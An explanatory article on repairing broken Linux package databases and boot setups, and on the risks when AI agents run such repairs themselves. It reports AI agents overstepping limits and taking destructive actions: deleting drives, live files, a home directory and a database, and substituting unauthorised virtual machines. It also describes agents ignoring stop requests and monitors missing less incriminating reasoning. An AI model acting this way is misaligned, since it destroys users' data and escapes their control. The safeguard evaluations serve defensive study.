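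Crane also blamed Cursor, which advertised protection against destructive commands. He had given the agent written safety rules, and it broke them. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

Crane and Cooper at first disagreed about how quickly Railway recovered the data. Crane wrote that he had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes and still had no answer after 30 hours. Cooper said the company restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Both can be true because the two times are counted from different moments. Crane later praised Cooper for acting quickly.

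Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the older API that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that API. An owner could replace a misused token within minutes, but before that change, replacing it would not have restored the deleted volume.

### Secrets in a chat

People asking for help with a login problem may paste in a whole settings file, including its passwords and tokens. The text then goes to the assistant's provider, which may store it or, depending on the settings, use it for training. If the owner shares the conversation through a public link, other people may find the secrets. An agent can expose secrets without anyone pasting them, because it normally sends the contents of any file it reads to the model. The owner may never have noticed that the file contained a token.

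An assistant rarely needs to see the secret itself. `passwd -S` shows whether a Linux account is locked without revealing the stored password, and `cryptsetup luksDump` prints details of a LUKS header but not the volume key. The owner can replace tokens and passwords in a settings file with a word such as `REMOVED` and still show the file's structure.

After a leak, the owner should cancel an exposed token or password and create a new one. Changing an exposed LUKS passphrase protects only the current header. The old passphrase still works with any earlier header backup, so the owner must also destroy those backups and make a new one. If someone may already have copied a backup, only re-encrypting the disk with a new volume key will shut them out. Re-encryption rewrites every block, so it is best to copy the files elsewhere first.

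## Package database repair

An interrupted update can leave a laptop unable to boot, and the owner may then have to repair the record of installed software as well as the boot files. Ubuntu and Debian use APT to work out which other packages each one needs and download them all, then `dpkg` to install them. Fedora divides the work the same way between DNF and RPM, while Arch uses `pacman` for both jobs.

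The package database records each installed package's version, files, and dependencies. When the owner asks for an update, the package manager mostly checks this record and not the files themselves, so the database can stop matching the files without anyone noticing. This can happen after a power cut during an update, after someone deletes a system file by hand, or after someone restores a snapshot that contains the programs but not the database. APT may then report that everything is up to date while a program can't start because a library is missing.

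`dpkg --verify`, `rpm -Va` and `pacman -Qkk` compare the package database with the files on disk without changing either. They also list settings files that the owner changed on purpose, so a long list doesn't necessarily indicate damage. According to the manual page *dpkg(1)*, `dpkg --verify` checks only the contents of files, so on Ubuntu it would miss the damage from a recursive `chmod`.

### Lock files

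A package manager locks its database while changing it so that no other program can change it at the same time. Automatic updates run in the background, so an owner can get the error "Could not get lock" without having started anything. Common advice is to delete the lock file. Linux Uprising's *How To Fix `Could not get lock /var/lib/dpkg/lock`* (2018) recommends this as a last resort.

For `dpkg`, the advice rests on a misunderstanding. The lock file stays on the disk permanently, and its presence means nothing. The kernel ties the lock to a running process and releases it when that process ends, even after a crash. As the APT developer Julian Andres Klode, in *Comment 2 for bug 1270541*, puts it, "If something is locked, something is still running somewhere." Deleting the file after its owner has died is therefore pointless, though usually harmless. Deleting it during an upgrade is dangerous:

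1. The upgrade holds a lock on the file and has read the list of packages into memory.
2. The owner deletes the file. The upgrade keeps its lock, but on a file that no longer has a name.
3. The owner starts a second installation, which finds no lock file, creates a new one and locks that.
4. Both programs now change packages and save their own versions of the database. Whichever saves last can erase what the other recorded.

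The new kernel may then be on disk while the database still lists the old one. The Debian Wiki warns that removing the lock files can corrupt the database or the filesystem and is "never a correct solution".

Ubuntu had a related fault even when nobody deleted anything. APT used to release its lock briefly each time it ran `dpkg`, and according to Launchpad's *dpkg frontend locking*, another program could take the lock in that gap. The first installation then failed partway through and could leave the system broken. The developers fixed this by adding a second lock, which APT holds for the whole installation.

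With `pacman`, the file itself is the lock. The program creates `/var/lib/pacman/db.lck` when it starts a change and removes it when it finishes. A crash can leave the file behind, and deleting it is then the right repair. The error message that atom77 posted to the Arch forum in *error* (2022) includes advice to remove the file if no package manager is running. ComputingForGeeks tested these errors with `pacman` 7.1 in October 2026 and found that a running package manager usually holds the lock. Deleting the file in that case lets a second `pacman` start, with much the same result as on Ubuntu.

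To tell whether an upgrade is still running, the owner should look for its process. According to Linuxize's *How to Fix APT and dpkg Lock Errors on Ubuntu and Debian*, `ps -p 1234 -o pid,etime,cmd`, with 1234 replaced by the process ID in APT's error, shows what the process is and how long it has run. If the error gives no ID, `sudo fuser -v /var/lib/dpkg/lock-frontend` finds the process, and `sudo fuser /var/lib/pacman/db.lck` does the same on Arch. A long running time doesn't prove that the process has frozen, because it may be waiting for an answer to a question in another window.

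If the process really has frozen, Debian Wiki recommends killing it and then running `dpkg --configure --pending` (`-a` is short for `--pending`), because the developers designed `dpkg` to survive a sudden stop. Linux Uprising gives the same command after the deletion. An owner whose system works after following both steps may credit the deletion, although the `dpkg` command probably made the repair.

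### From checks to forceful repairs

| Fault | Tools | Read-only check | Mild repair | Forceful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | APT, `dpkg` | `fuser -v /var/lib/dpkg/lock-frontend` | Wait, or close the other program | Kill the frozen process, then `dpkg --configure -a` |
| Lock | DNF, RPM | `ps aux`, looking for `dnf`, `rpm` or `packagekitd` | Wait, or close the other program | Kill the frozen process, then `dnf check` |
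| Lock | `pacman` | `fuser /var/lib/pacman/db.lck` | Wait, or close the other program | Delete `db.lck` once no package program is running |
| Interrupted installation | APT, `dpkg` | `dpkg --audit` | `dpkg --configure -a` | `dpkg --force-remove-reinstreq --remove` |
| Interrupted installation | DNF, RPM | `dnf check` and `rpm -Va` | `dnf reinstall` for the affected packages | `rpm -e --justdb --nodeps`, which deletes only the record |
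| Interrupted installation | `pacman` | `pacman -Qk` and `/var/log/pacman.log` | Repeat the whole upgrade | Unpack packages by hand |
| Broken dependencies | APT, `dpkg` | `apt-get -s -f install` | `apt --fix-broken install`, after reading the removal list | `dpkg --force-depends` |
| Broken dependencies | DNF, RPM | `dnf check` | `dnf distro-sync`, after reading the removal list | `rpm --nodeps` |
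| Broken dependencies | `pacman` | `pacman -Dk` | `pacman -Syu` | `pacman -Rdd` |
| Damaged database | `dpkg` | `dpkg --audit` | Copy back a saved `status` file | Edit `status` by hand |
| Damaged database | RPM | `rpm -qa`, watching for errors | Back up the folder, then `rpmdb --rebuilddb` | Re-create the database from a list of packages |
| Damaged database | `pacman` | `pacman -Dk` | Restore a saved copy of `/var/lib/pacman/local` | `pacman -S --overwrite` |

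### Interrupted installations

`dpkg` installs a package in two stages. It first unpacks the new files and backs up the old ones in case something goes wrong. It then configures the package by running a setup script. For an Ubuntu kernel, that script triggers the creation of a new boot image. A kernel at the "unpacked" stage is on the disk but lacks the boot image it needs to start, which is probably what happened on Shlegeris's machine. `dpkg --audit` lists packages stuck at this stage, and `dpkg --configure -a` finishes configuring them.

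`dpkg --configure -a` is a good first repair because it only completes work that the owner has already requested. It can fail again if the setup script has a bug. In that case, the Debian Wiki advises installing a corrected version of the package, even if the owner wants to remove it. Forcing removal with `--force-remove-reinstreq` may leave some of the package's files behind with no record of them.

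Interruptions are riskier with `pacman`, because it deletes a package's old files before unpacking the new ones and leaves some tasks, including rebuilding the boot image, until it has installed every package. After a power cut, the database may therefore list the new kernel as installed even though the boot image has not been rebuilt, and an ordinary upgrade may skip that kernel as already up to date. ArchWiki's *pacman* recommends booting from a USB stick, finding the failed upgrade's packages in `pacman`'s log, and reinstalling them all so that the right scripts run.

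### Partial upgrades, mixed repositories and forced installs

Suppose a photo viewer and a mail program on an Arch laptop share a library, and a new version of the viewer needs a new version of that library. `pacman -Sy viewer` refreshes the package list, then installs the new viewer and the new library without upgrading the mail program. The mail program no longer starts because it still needs the old library. `pacman -Syu` would have upgraded everything together, including a mail program rebuilt for the new library. ArchWiki's *System maintenance* therefore tells users never to run `-Sy` on its own.

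The error after a partial upgrade gives the name of a missing library file. ArchWiki advises against creating a link with that name that points to the new file. Developers change a library's name when the new version is incompatible with the old one, so the link hides the error without making the program work properly.

Mixing repositories causes a similar mismatch. A repository is an online collection of packages built to work together. Linux Pro Magazine's *Fixing broken packages in Debian systems* lists packages from Debian's testing versions, from third parties and from other Debian-based systems among the causes of broken dependencies. Deleting the foreign repository from the settings doesn't remove the packages installed from it. The owner has to go back to older versions, and `dpkg` doesn't check dependencies when it downgrades a package. According to its manual, downgrading essential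 components can make the whole system unusable.

Forced installs skip the check that would have revealed the mismatch. `--force-depends` turns dependency errors into warnings, and `--force-conflicts` usually leads to one package overwriting another's files. Neither changes what the software needs. *Manually fixing apt's "Unmet dependencies" error* describes an administrator who was moving a server from Debian 12 to 13, saw a screen full of harmless warnings, and pressed Ctrl-C to investigate. Unmet dependencies then prevented the upgrade from resuming. The administrators eventually deleted the dependency lines of the affected packages from `dpkg`'s `status` file, which the account calls a "big fat lie". APT then ran, but the edit had not changed the installed library, which was the wrong version, so the `openssl` program stopped with an error.

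The `pacman` error "exists in filesystem" can also have several causes. The file may belong to another package, the user may have installed it by hand, or the database may have lost the package's file list. Running `pacman -Qo` with the file's path shows whether another package owns it. An assistant that sees only the error may suggest `--overwrite`, which is reasonable for a lost file list but in the other cases may replace something the user needs. ArchWiki mentions careless use of this option as a possible cause of a corrupted boot image.

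### Reading a simulated transaction

Most package managers can list what a command would do before doing it. With APT, the option is `-s`. In this invented example, an assistant has recommended a program for a scanner:

```
$ apt-get -s install scanhelper
The following packages will be REMOVED:
  gnome-shell network-manager ubuntu-desktop
The following NEW packages will be installed:
  libscan4 scanhelper
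0 upgraded, 2 newly installed, 3 to remove and 41 not upgraded.
```

The removal list shows the danger. Installing a scanner program shouldn't require removing the desktop, and without `network-manager`, which runs the Wi-Fi, the owner may be unable to download any of the three packages again. The last line suggests a cause: the laptop is 41 updates behind, and the new library may conflict with something old. Simulating a full upgrade first might show a way to install the program without any removals.

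Removing packages can be a normal part of an upgrade. Arch Linux's *APT-GET(8)* explains that `dist-upgrade` may remove less important packages to upgrade more important ones, and a new library often replaces an old one. The owner should look for removals unrelated to the request.

`dnf` lists its planned changes and stops if the user adds `--assumeno`. `pacman` always lists its planned changes before asking for confirmation, and with `-p` it only prints the list. `dpkg` simulates a change only if `--no-act` comes before the action. `dpkg --no-act --purge foo` is a simulation, but `dpkg --purge foo --no-act` deletes `foo` and its settings, then looks for a package called `--no-act`. Copied commands often include `-y` or `--noconfirm`, which skip the confirmation prompt, so the owner should remove these options.

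A simulation covers only the choice of packages. It won't predict a power cut or a faulty setup script, and it relies on the package list already on the machine, which may be out of date.

### The Pop!_OS case of 2021

In 2021 Linus Sebastian, of the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips, filmed himself moving from Windows to Pop!_OS, a version of Linux from the computer maker System76. He destroyed his desktop environment while trying to install the games program Steam, as GamingOnLinux's *System76 patches APT for Pop!_OS to prevent users breaking their systems* (2021) reports.

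Steam needs 32-bit packages, and System76 had failed to publish the 32-bit version of one package. According to an explanation quoted in a reader's comment on GamingOnLinux (2021), APT could install Steam only by replacing that package with Ubuntu's older version, which meant removing Pop!_OS's own packages. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* suggests that the faulty package data came with the installation image and that updating first might have avoided the loss, though its author couldn't confirm this.

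When Linus Sebastian tried to install Steam on Pop!_OS, APT listed the essential packages it would remove and required him to type "Yes, do as I say!", which he did. He had used the normal command for installing Steam, and the warning appeared in the middle of a long and confusing list. He had to type the phrase exactly, so he must have read at least that part. No AI system was involved, but approval prompts for AI agents also depend on users paying attention to what they approve.

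System76 changed its copy of APT to hide the prompt. APT's developers went further in version 2.3.12, released on 17 November 2021. According to Launchpad's *apt 2.3.12 source package in Debian* (2021), APT no longer removes essential or protected packages to solve a dependency problem, and users must add an option to the command to remove one. *Bug#940965* (lorenzo, 2025) quotes Klode's clarification that the option applies only to packages the user names. GamingOnLinux's *APT 2.3.12 package manager updated will no longer let you break everything* (2021) notes that the error message doesn't explain how to override the refusal.

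APT's developers deliberately left the override out of the message shown when APT refuses to remove an essential package. In Debian's *Bug#1052133* (2023), a user complained that the old prompt had gone. A reply on Debian's mailing list said the developers had "obfuscated" the override because users broke their systems, then gave the option, `--allow-remove-essential`. If an owner pastes in the refusal and asks how to get past it, an assistant can supply the option from the manual in seconds, which removes the protection of having to look it up.

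The change also covers only packages marked "essential" or "protected", which are mostly basic commands and components needed to boot. On many systems the desktop is marked as neither, so APT can still remove it after an ordinary yes-or-no prompt, as in the scanner example.

### Why advice ages quickly

The commands for repairing a package database depend on the distribution and often on its release. O'Reilly's *Recovering from a corrupted RPM database* recommends deleting files whose names begin with `__db` from `/var/lib/rpm`. These files belong to an old database format, which Fedora replaced in version 33, according to Fedora's *Sqlite RpmDB*. On a newer Fedora system, `rm -f` finds no such files and reports no error, so an owner may think the repair worked.

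*RPM Database Recovery* recommends running `lsof | grep /var/lib/rpm` before deleting lock files in the old format. Empty output is meant to show that no program has the database open. Fedora's *Relocate RPM database to /usr* describes a later change that moved the database to `/usr/lib/sysimage/rpm` and left a link at the old path. Because `lsof` lists files by their real location, the search would probably find nothing on such a system, even during an upgrade.

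Repair advice can also rely on features too new for the owner's system. heise's *Update for APT* reports that APT 3.2, released in 2026, is the first version that can undo package changes. Linuxiac's *Debian’s APT 3.2 Arrives With New Solver Work and History Rollback Features* lists commands such as `apt history-undo`. According to Linux Adictos' *APT 3.2 introduces history with undo and rollback in Debian and Ubuntu*, these commands arrive in Ubuntu 26.04 and Debian 14. An owner who counts on them to reverse a repair on an older release will find out too late that they are missing.

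A language model is trained on advice for all these systems and may mix it up. Often the resulting command only produces an error, since Fedora has no `apt` command by default and the kernel package is called `linux` on Arch and `kernel` on Fedora. The mistake is dangerous when the command runs. For example, deleting a stale lock file is correct for `pacman` but wrong for `dpkg`, and a model could easily suggest it for `dpkg` too. How often models make such mistakes is unknown. The owner can reduce the risk by including in the question the contents of `/etc/os-release`, which names the distribution and version.

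### Saved copies and reinstalling

Debian and Ubuntu keep the previous version of the `status` file as `/var/lib/dpkg/status-old`, and Jörg-Volker (2011), in *Re*, notes that the system also saves a daily copy in `/var/backups`. An owner who restores either copy should save the damaged file first, then reinstall any packages APT logged as changed after that copy was made.

These copies are normally on the same disk as the original. Watson (2006) explains in *Debian-Ubuntu weakness to filesystem corruption recovery* that they protect against bugs in `dpkg`, not filesystem damage. They also leave out the lists of each package's files, which are in a separate folder. In the forum thread *Recreated part of /var/lib/dpkg/info; apt reinstall now fails*, the `status` file seemed intact, but some of those lists were missing and every attempt to reinstall a package failed.

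RPM doesn't keep a backup copy of its package database by default. It comes with a script that saves a daily list of installed packages, but the script may not be active. The usual repair, `rpmdb --rebuilddb`, discards any records it can't read, according to the manual page *rpmdb(8)*. The files of those packages stay on the disk, but RPM will no longer update them. Arago (2003) reported that a rebuild shrank the main database file to 75% of its original size. A smaller file doesn't prove that records were lost, because a rebuild also removes wasted space. Counting the packages with `rpm -qa | wc -l` before and after the rebuild is a better test, and it is safer to copy the database folder first in case the number falls.

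Even checking a database can have side effects. In a Red Hat bug report, an administrator tested the database with the general-purpose tool `sqlite3`. The result was "ok", but the tool deleted two helper files when it closed, and ordinary users could not list packages until root next ran an RPM command.

`pacman` keeps the packages it downloads, so an owner can return to an older version without a network connection. `pacman -Scc`, a common suggestion for freeing disk space, deletes them all. ArchWiki recommends that owners back up the package database themselves.

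Reinstalling a single package is often safer than editing its record, because the package manager then writes the files and the record together. If a list of packages survives, *RPM Database Recovery* suggests that re-creating a badly damaged database may be easier than fixing it. Reinstalling the whole system makes sense when many file lists are missing, or when packages from several repositories are so mixed that nobody can tell which versions belong. Before reinstalling the system, the owner should copy their documents, the settings in `/etc` and the list of installed packages to another drive, since the installer may erase the disk. If the kernel's log shows read errors, a failing drive probably damaged the database, and the owner should copy the drive before attempting any repair.

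## Assistants that run the commands themselves

Unlike a chat assistant, an agent runs each command itself, reads the output and chooses the next one, often within seconds. That speed can help the agent check its work as it goes, for example by listing a folder to see whether a file has arrived. But if its commands depend on a false assumption about the machine, each new command builds on the same mistake.

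Even rare mistakes matter in a long session. If an agent takes 20 steps and each depends on a separate assumption with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 67%. In practice, several steps often share one assumption, so one wrong assumption can invalidate all the steps after it.

The owner may also have no time to step in. The agent that erased PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Even an owner who is watching may not be able to stop the agent. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account in February 2026. OpenClaw had worked as intended on a small test inbox, but in her real one it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and kept going when she told it to stop.

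### False beliefs in the recorded cases

An agent may wrongly assume that a command worked. In July 2025, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, reported losing files while the agent was moving them into a new folder. The command to create the folder had failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file into a missing folder can rename the file instead, so each file the agent moved could overwrite the one before. Listing the folder first would have revealed the problem. Shlegeris's agent made a similar mistake when it took a rebuilt boot menu as proof that an upgrade had succeeded.

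*Incident 1433* (2026) in the AI Incident Database records a report from a user of Antigravity, Google's coding program with a built-in agent. On 27 November 2025, the agent was supposed to clear a project's cache, a folder of temporary files, but it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. The user said that attempts to recover the files had largely failed. The entry doesn't explain how the agent arrived at that path.

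**Assuming a folder held only copies.** In the September 2026 case behind TechRadar's headline, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analysed stock-options data. He told it to copy the files it needed, test its repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. Git, which kept the project's history, could still list thousands of file names but had lost the contents.

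Working on a copy normally protects the original, but not if the copy links back to it. A similar risk can arise when rescuing a Linux laptop. To reinstall GRUB, the owner attaches the laptop's real partitions to a folder in the recovery system, usually `/mnt`. If an agent then cleans up with `rm -rf /mnt` before detaching them, it deletes the laptop's files.

**A cleanup step deleted the wrong path.** Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss from August 2026. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, had asked Claude for a script to remove temporary files left by other agents. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, including his home directory, which held his own files. The script correctly identified these folders as dangerous to delete. The test then cleaned up by deleting the path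 stored in a variable, which was still set to the home directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late to prevent the loss but recovered most of his data from other records.

Anthropic's software had twice switched the session to an older model for safety reasons before the test ran. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch contributed, because the newer model might have noticed the reused variable. That is possible, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with the newer model.

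All four accounts come from the affected users. The junctions case rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Tom's Hardware offers no independent confirmation of Guillemot's account. Google said only that it knew of the Antigravity report and was investigating. The PocketOS case has better evidence because the cloud provider published its own account of the incident.

Three of the four losses happened during cleanup and the other while moving files. Only the junctions case was part of a repair, and that repair was to a program's code, not to a faulty computer. The cases can't provide an incident rate, because nobody has counted the sessions in which the same agents did no damage, and people rarely post about those. The cases are still relevant because a repair agent also has to determine whether its last command worked and what its next one will change.

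### Developers' own tests

AI companies publish a system card with most major models, describing the risks they tested for. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, has included a test of destructive actions in several of its cards. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) traces this test to the finding that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the session. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.2-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

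The test similarly adds changes and data to the agent's workspace during a coding task and measures whether they survive. The table combines results from that card with those from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A score of 1 is perfect.

| Model | Date of card | Avoided destructive actions | Avoided them and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | December 2025 | 0.66 | Not given |
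| GPT-5.1-Codex | December 2025 | 0.70 | Not given |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | December 2025 | 0.75 | Not given |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | Not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 0.88 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

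Avoidance improved until GPT-5.3-Codex and then levelled off. The GPT-5.6 models scored lower but aren't necessarily more careless, because OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious and dropped those instructions for GPT-5.6. The last column is a better guide to useful work, because an agent that did nothing would presumably score 1 for avoidance.

A harder test in the GPT-5.4 card required the agent to undo its own changes after a long session without disturbing the simulated user's. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 0.88 on the ordinary test, scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work and 0.01 for undoing its own changes perfectly. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.53 and 0.18. A repair agent that has tried several fixes faces a similar task when it has to restore the original settings, so the score on the ordinary test could give an owner too much confidence.

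Both tests are about protecting someone's edits in a code project. Neither includes a faulty disk or a misleading error message, so a model could score 1 on both and still choose the wrong repair.

### The substituted virtual machines

The GPT-5.6 card also describes an incident from OpenAI's own use of the model. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server), here called 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked for them in one part of the system and didn't find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

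The agent should have suspected from the missing names that it was looking in the wrong place. A laptop owner could run into the same problem by asking an agent to check `/dev/sda2` when the drive is NVMe and the partition is `/dev/nvme0n1p2`. "Not found" is then a reason to run `lsblk -f` or ask the owner rather than guess by choosing the nearest partition.

The published account is a summary from OpenAI's automated monitor, so outsiders can't check the full log. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on simulated versions of its internal coding work. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible for the difference. It advises users to supervise the model's coding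 work, particularly in long sessions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar behaviour. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name. Anthropic's internal log also includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a project. The company discusses this overeagerness in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

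### OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol did. The overview gives no score on the older destructive-action test, so readers can't compare Astra directly with the models in the table.

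OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports another test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. This test is closer to the virtual machine case, but it measures whether the model stays within its limits, not whether it loses data.

The drop in flags calls for caution for two reasons. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour largely from the model's written reasoning. According to the overview, Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, so if the monitor works the same way, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour it missed. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, also objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from flags raised in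 everyday tasks. Everyday tasks are the ones that matter to a laptop owner, but the simulation covered coding work at an AI company.

### Sandboxes and command classifiers

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach. By default, Codex running on a user's own computer can change files only in the current project folder and can't use the network, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A working sandbox of this kind should stop an agent from erasing a whole drive.

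Such a sandbox blocks right and wrong repairs alike, because the boot image, the package database and the raw disk are all outside any project folder. Codex lets the user approve a command that fails in the sandbox and run it with full access, without the sandbox's protection.

Claude Code's command classifier is an AI model that works in two stages. A quick filter leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far:

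| Version | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying to use but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 harmful cases, so the true rate could be well above or below that. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the miss rate was 11%.

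In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. A laptop owner's request is often just as vague. "Do whatever it takes to make it boot" could seem to authorise almost any repair.

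The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and removes the output of commands because it may contain instructions planted by an attacker. If an agent runs `lsblk -f`, the classifier receives the command but not what it printed, so it can't determine whether `/dev/sda2` is the damaged partition or the one with the photographs.

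### Checking a command before it runs

Other safeguards examine the command itself. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads each Linux shell command just before an agent runs it. The program first undoes common disguises, such as encoded text, then scores the command by what it does, which files it affects and whether it matches a known dangerous pattern. A language model judges the cases the rules leave in doubt, which were 23 of the 549 commands in the main test.

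In that test, CARE caught 167 of 220 dangerous commands (75.9%) and wrongly blocked 3 of 329 safe ones (0.9%). An IBM safety model caught 82% of the dangerous commands but blocked 46% of the safe ones. CARE's average delay is about two thousandths of a second.

Those results may not apply to repairs. Most of the dangerous commands came from collections of simulated attacks, while the safe ones were mainly everyday searches and programming tasks. An additional set of harmless commands excluded any that used `sudo` or wrote to files under `/etc`, as many repairs do. Since CARE treats writing to system files as suspicious, it could block much more than 0.9% of correct repairs.

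CARE judges each command separately, without using the user's request or the earlier conversation. This makes it harder to manipulate through misleading text, but it also leaves CARE with no information about the fault the command is supposed to fix.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a program that checks something simpler, whether a command can work as written. The program uses the shell to check the syntax, looks for the tool on the machine, and compares each option with the tool's help text. Althoubi introduced errors into 1,986 valid commands for 482 tools to make 7,944 invalid ones. The program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. Options caused most of the difficulty because help texts are incomplete. Checking only the syntax and whether the tool was present caught half the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones.

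A check like this would reject some repair advice meant for the wrong version of Linux, such as an `apt` command on a Fedora system where that program isn't installed. But it would accept `rm /var/lib/dpkg/lock` during an Ubuntu upgrade, because the command is valid. Althoubi says the method can't detect valid commands that have harmful effects. He also tested 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all of them were valid. The sample is small, but it suggests that badly formed commands may not be the main problem with current models.

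Althoubi compared file edits that specify a line number with edits that quote the text to be replaced. When someone had added or removed one line above the target, edits by line number changed the wrong place in 99.1% of files without reporting an error. Edits that quoted the text exactly either worked or failed visibly. An agent correcting a disk identifier in the bootloader's settings is therefore much safer quoting the old identifier than asking to replace line 12.

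### Undoing a failed repair and trying again

Stratus can undo a failed change before trying another, which reduces the harm from a wrong diagnosis. Each failed repair is also some evidence against the suspected cause.

The laptop example shows where this approach fails. Suppose an agent tries repairs for the four suspected causes one at a time, starting with the most likely, until one works, and each repair fixes only its own fault. With the earlier illustrative probabilities (0.50 for the boot image, 0.20 for the identifier, 0.20 for the filesystem and 0.10 for the drive), the agent needs 1.9 attempts on average. The first two repairs are easy to undo if the agent has saved the old files.

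The first two repairs fail on 30 laptops in 100, and the agent then tries a filesystem repair. On ten of those 30, the fault is a failing drive, so the filesystem repair writes to hardware that may lose more data with each use. Software can't undo that damage, but a disk image made before the filesystem repair would preserve whatever the drive could still read.

Undo systems also have to detect that something went wrong. Althoubi points out that a rollback triggered by an error won't start if a command does damage without reporting one. `xfs_repair` can delete files and still return a success code. If the laptop then boots, the agent has no obvious reason to undo the repair.

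### A valid command for the wrong fault

The safeguards described so far can stop many bad commands, but few check whether the diagnosis is correct. Suppose two laptops stop at `Failed to mount /sysroot`, and on each an agent proposes running `xfs_repair -L`, which erases the XFS log, on the correct partition. On laptop A, erasing the log is a reasonable last resort because the log is damaged, the partition won't mount from a recovery medium either, and the owner has a disk image. On laptop B, the new boot image lacks the XFS driver, so erasing the log can only do harm.

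The command is the same on both laptops, so a safeguard that examines only the command must treat them the same way. The table shows what each design would probably do, based on how it works. None of the researchers tested this example.

| Safeguard | What it examines | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Which files and devices the command can reach | Blocks both, or allows both once the owner grants full access |
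| Anthropic's classifier | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Treats both alike if the request and the earlier commands were the same |
| CARE | The command and the files it affects | Treats both alike |
| Althoubi's program | Syntax, program name and options | Allows both |
| Undo and retry | Whether the repair worked | Detects that laptop B still won't start, but only after erasing the log |

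Blocking both may be the best of these outcomes for an owner without an image. But it would prevent the repair laptop A needs, and laptop B's owner would still not know about the missing driver.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how this works in practice. It put ten automated methods in charge of three online applications and introduced about 60 faults into each application over the course of an hour. About six faults were active at a time, each for four to 12 minutes, and the methods got a chance to act every two minutes. One method followed fixed rules, and the others used a language model, either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

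For each fault, a method could earn equal credit for linking the right alerts to it, finding the cause, and repairing it. The best total was 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended. The short time limits make this a stress test, and the agents in Clark and colleagues' tests did far better when given one problem at a time.

The researchers also measured intervention risk:

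risk = (actions outside the affected area + forbidden attempts) ÷ (actions carried out + forbidden attempts)

If an agent carries out 20 actions, four of them on services unrelated to the incident, and also attempts one forbidden action, its risk is 5 ÷ 21, or 0.24. No method attempted a forbidden action, so each risk score below is the share of actions carried out on unrelated services. The last column shows the disruption to users as a percentage of the disruption in a run where nobody intervened, so a figure above 100% means the method disrupted users more than doing nothing.

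| Method and model | Causes found | Faults repaired | Intervention risk | Disruption compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.217 | 86.9% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.5% | 0% | 0.349 | 100.8% |
| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 39.8% | 0% | 0.015 | 150.5% |
| RAG, GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.5% | 0% | 0.000 | 93.5% |
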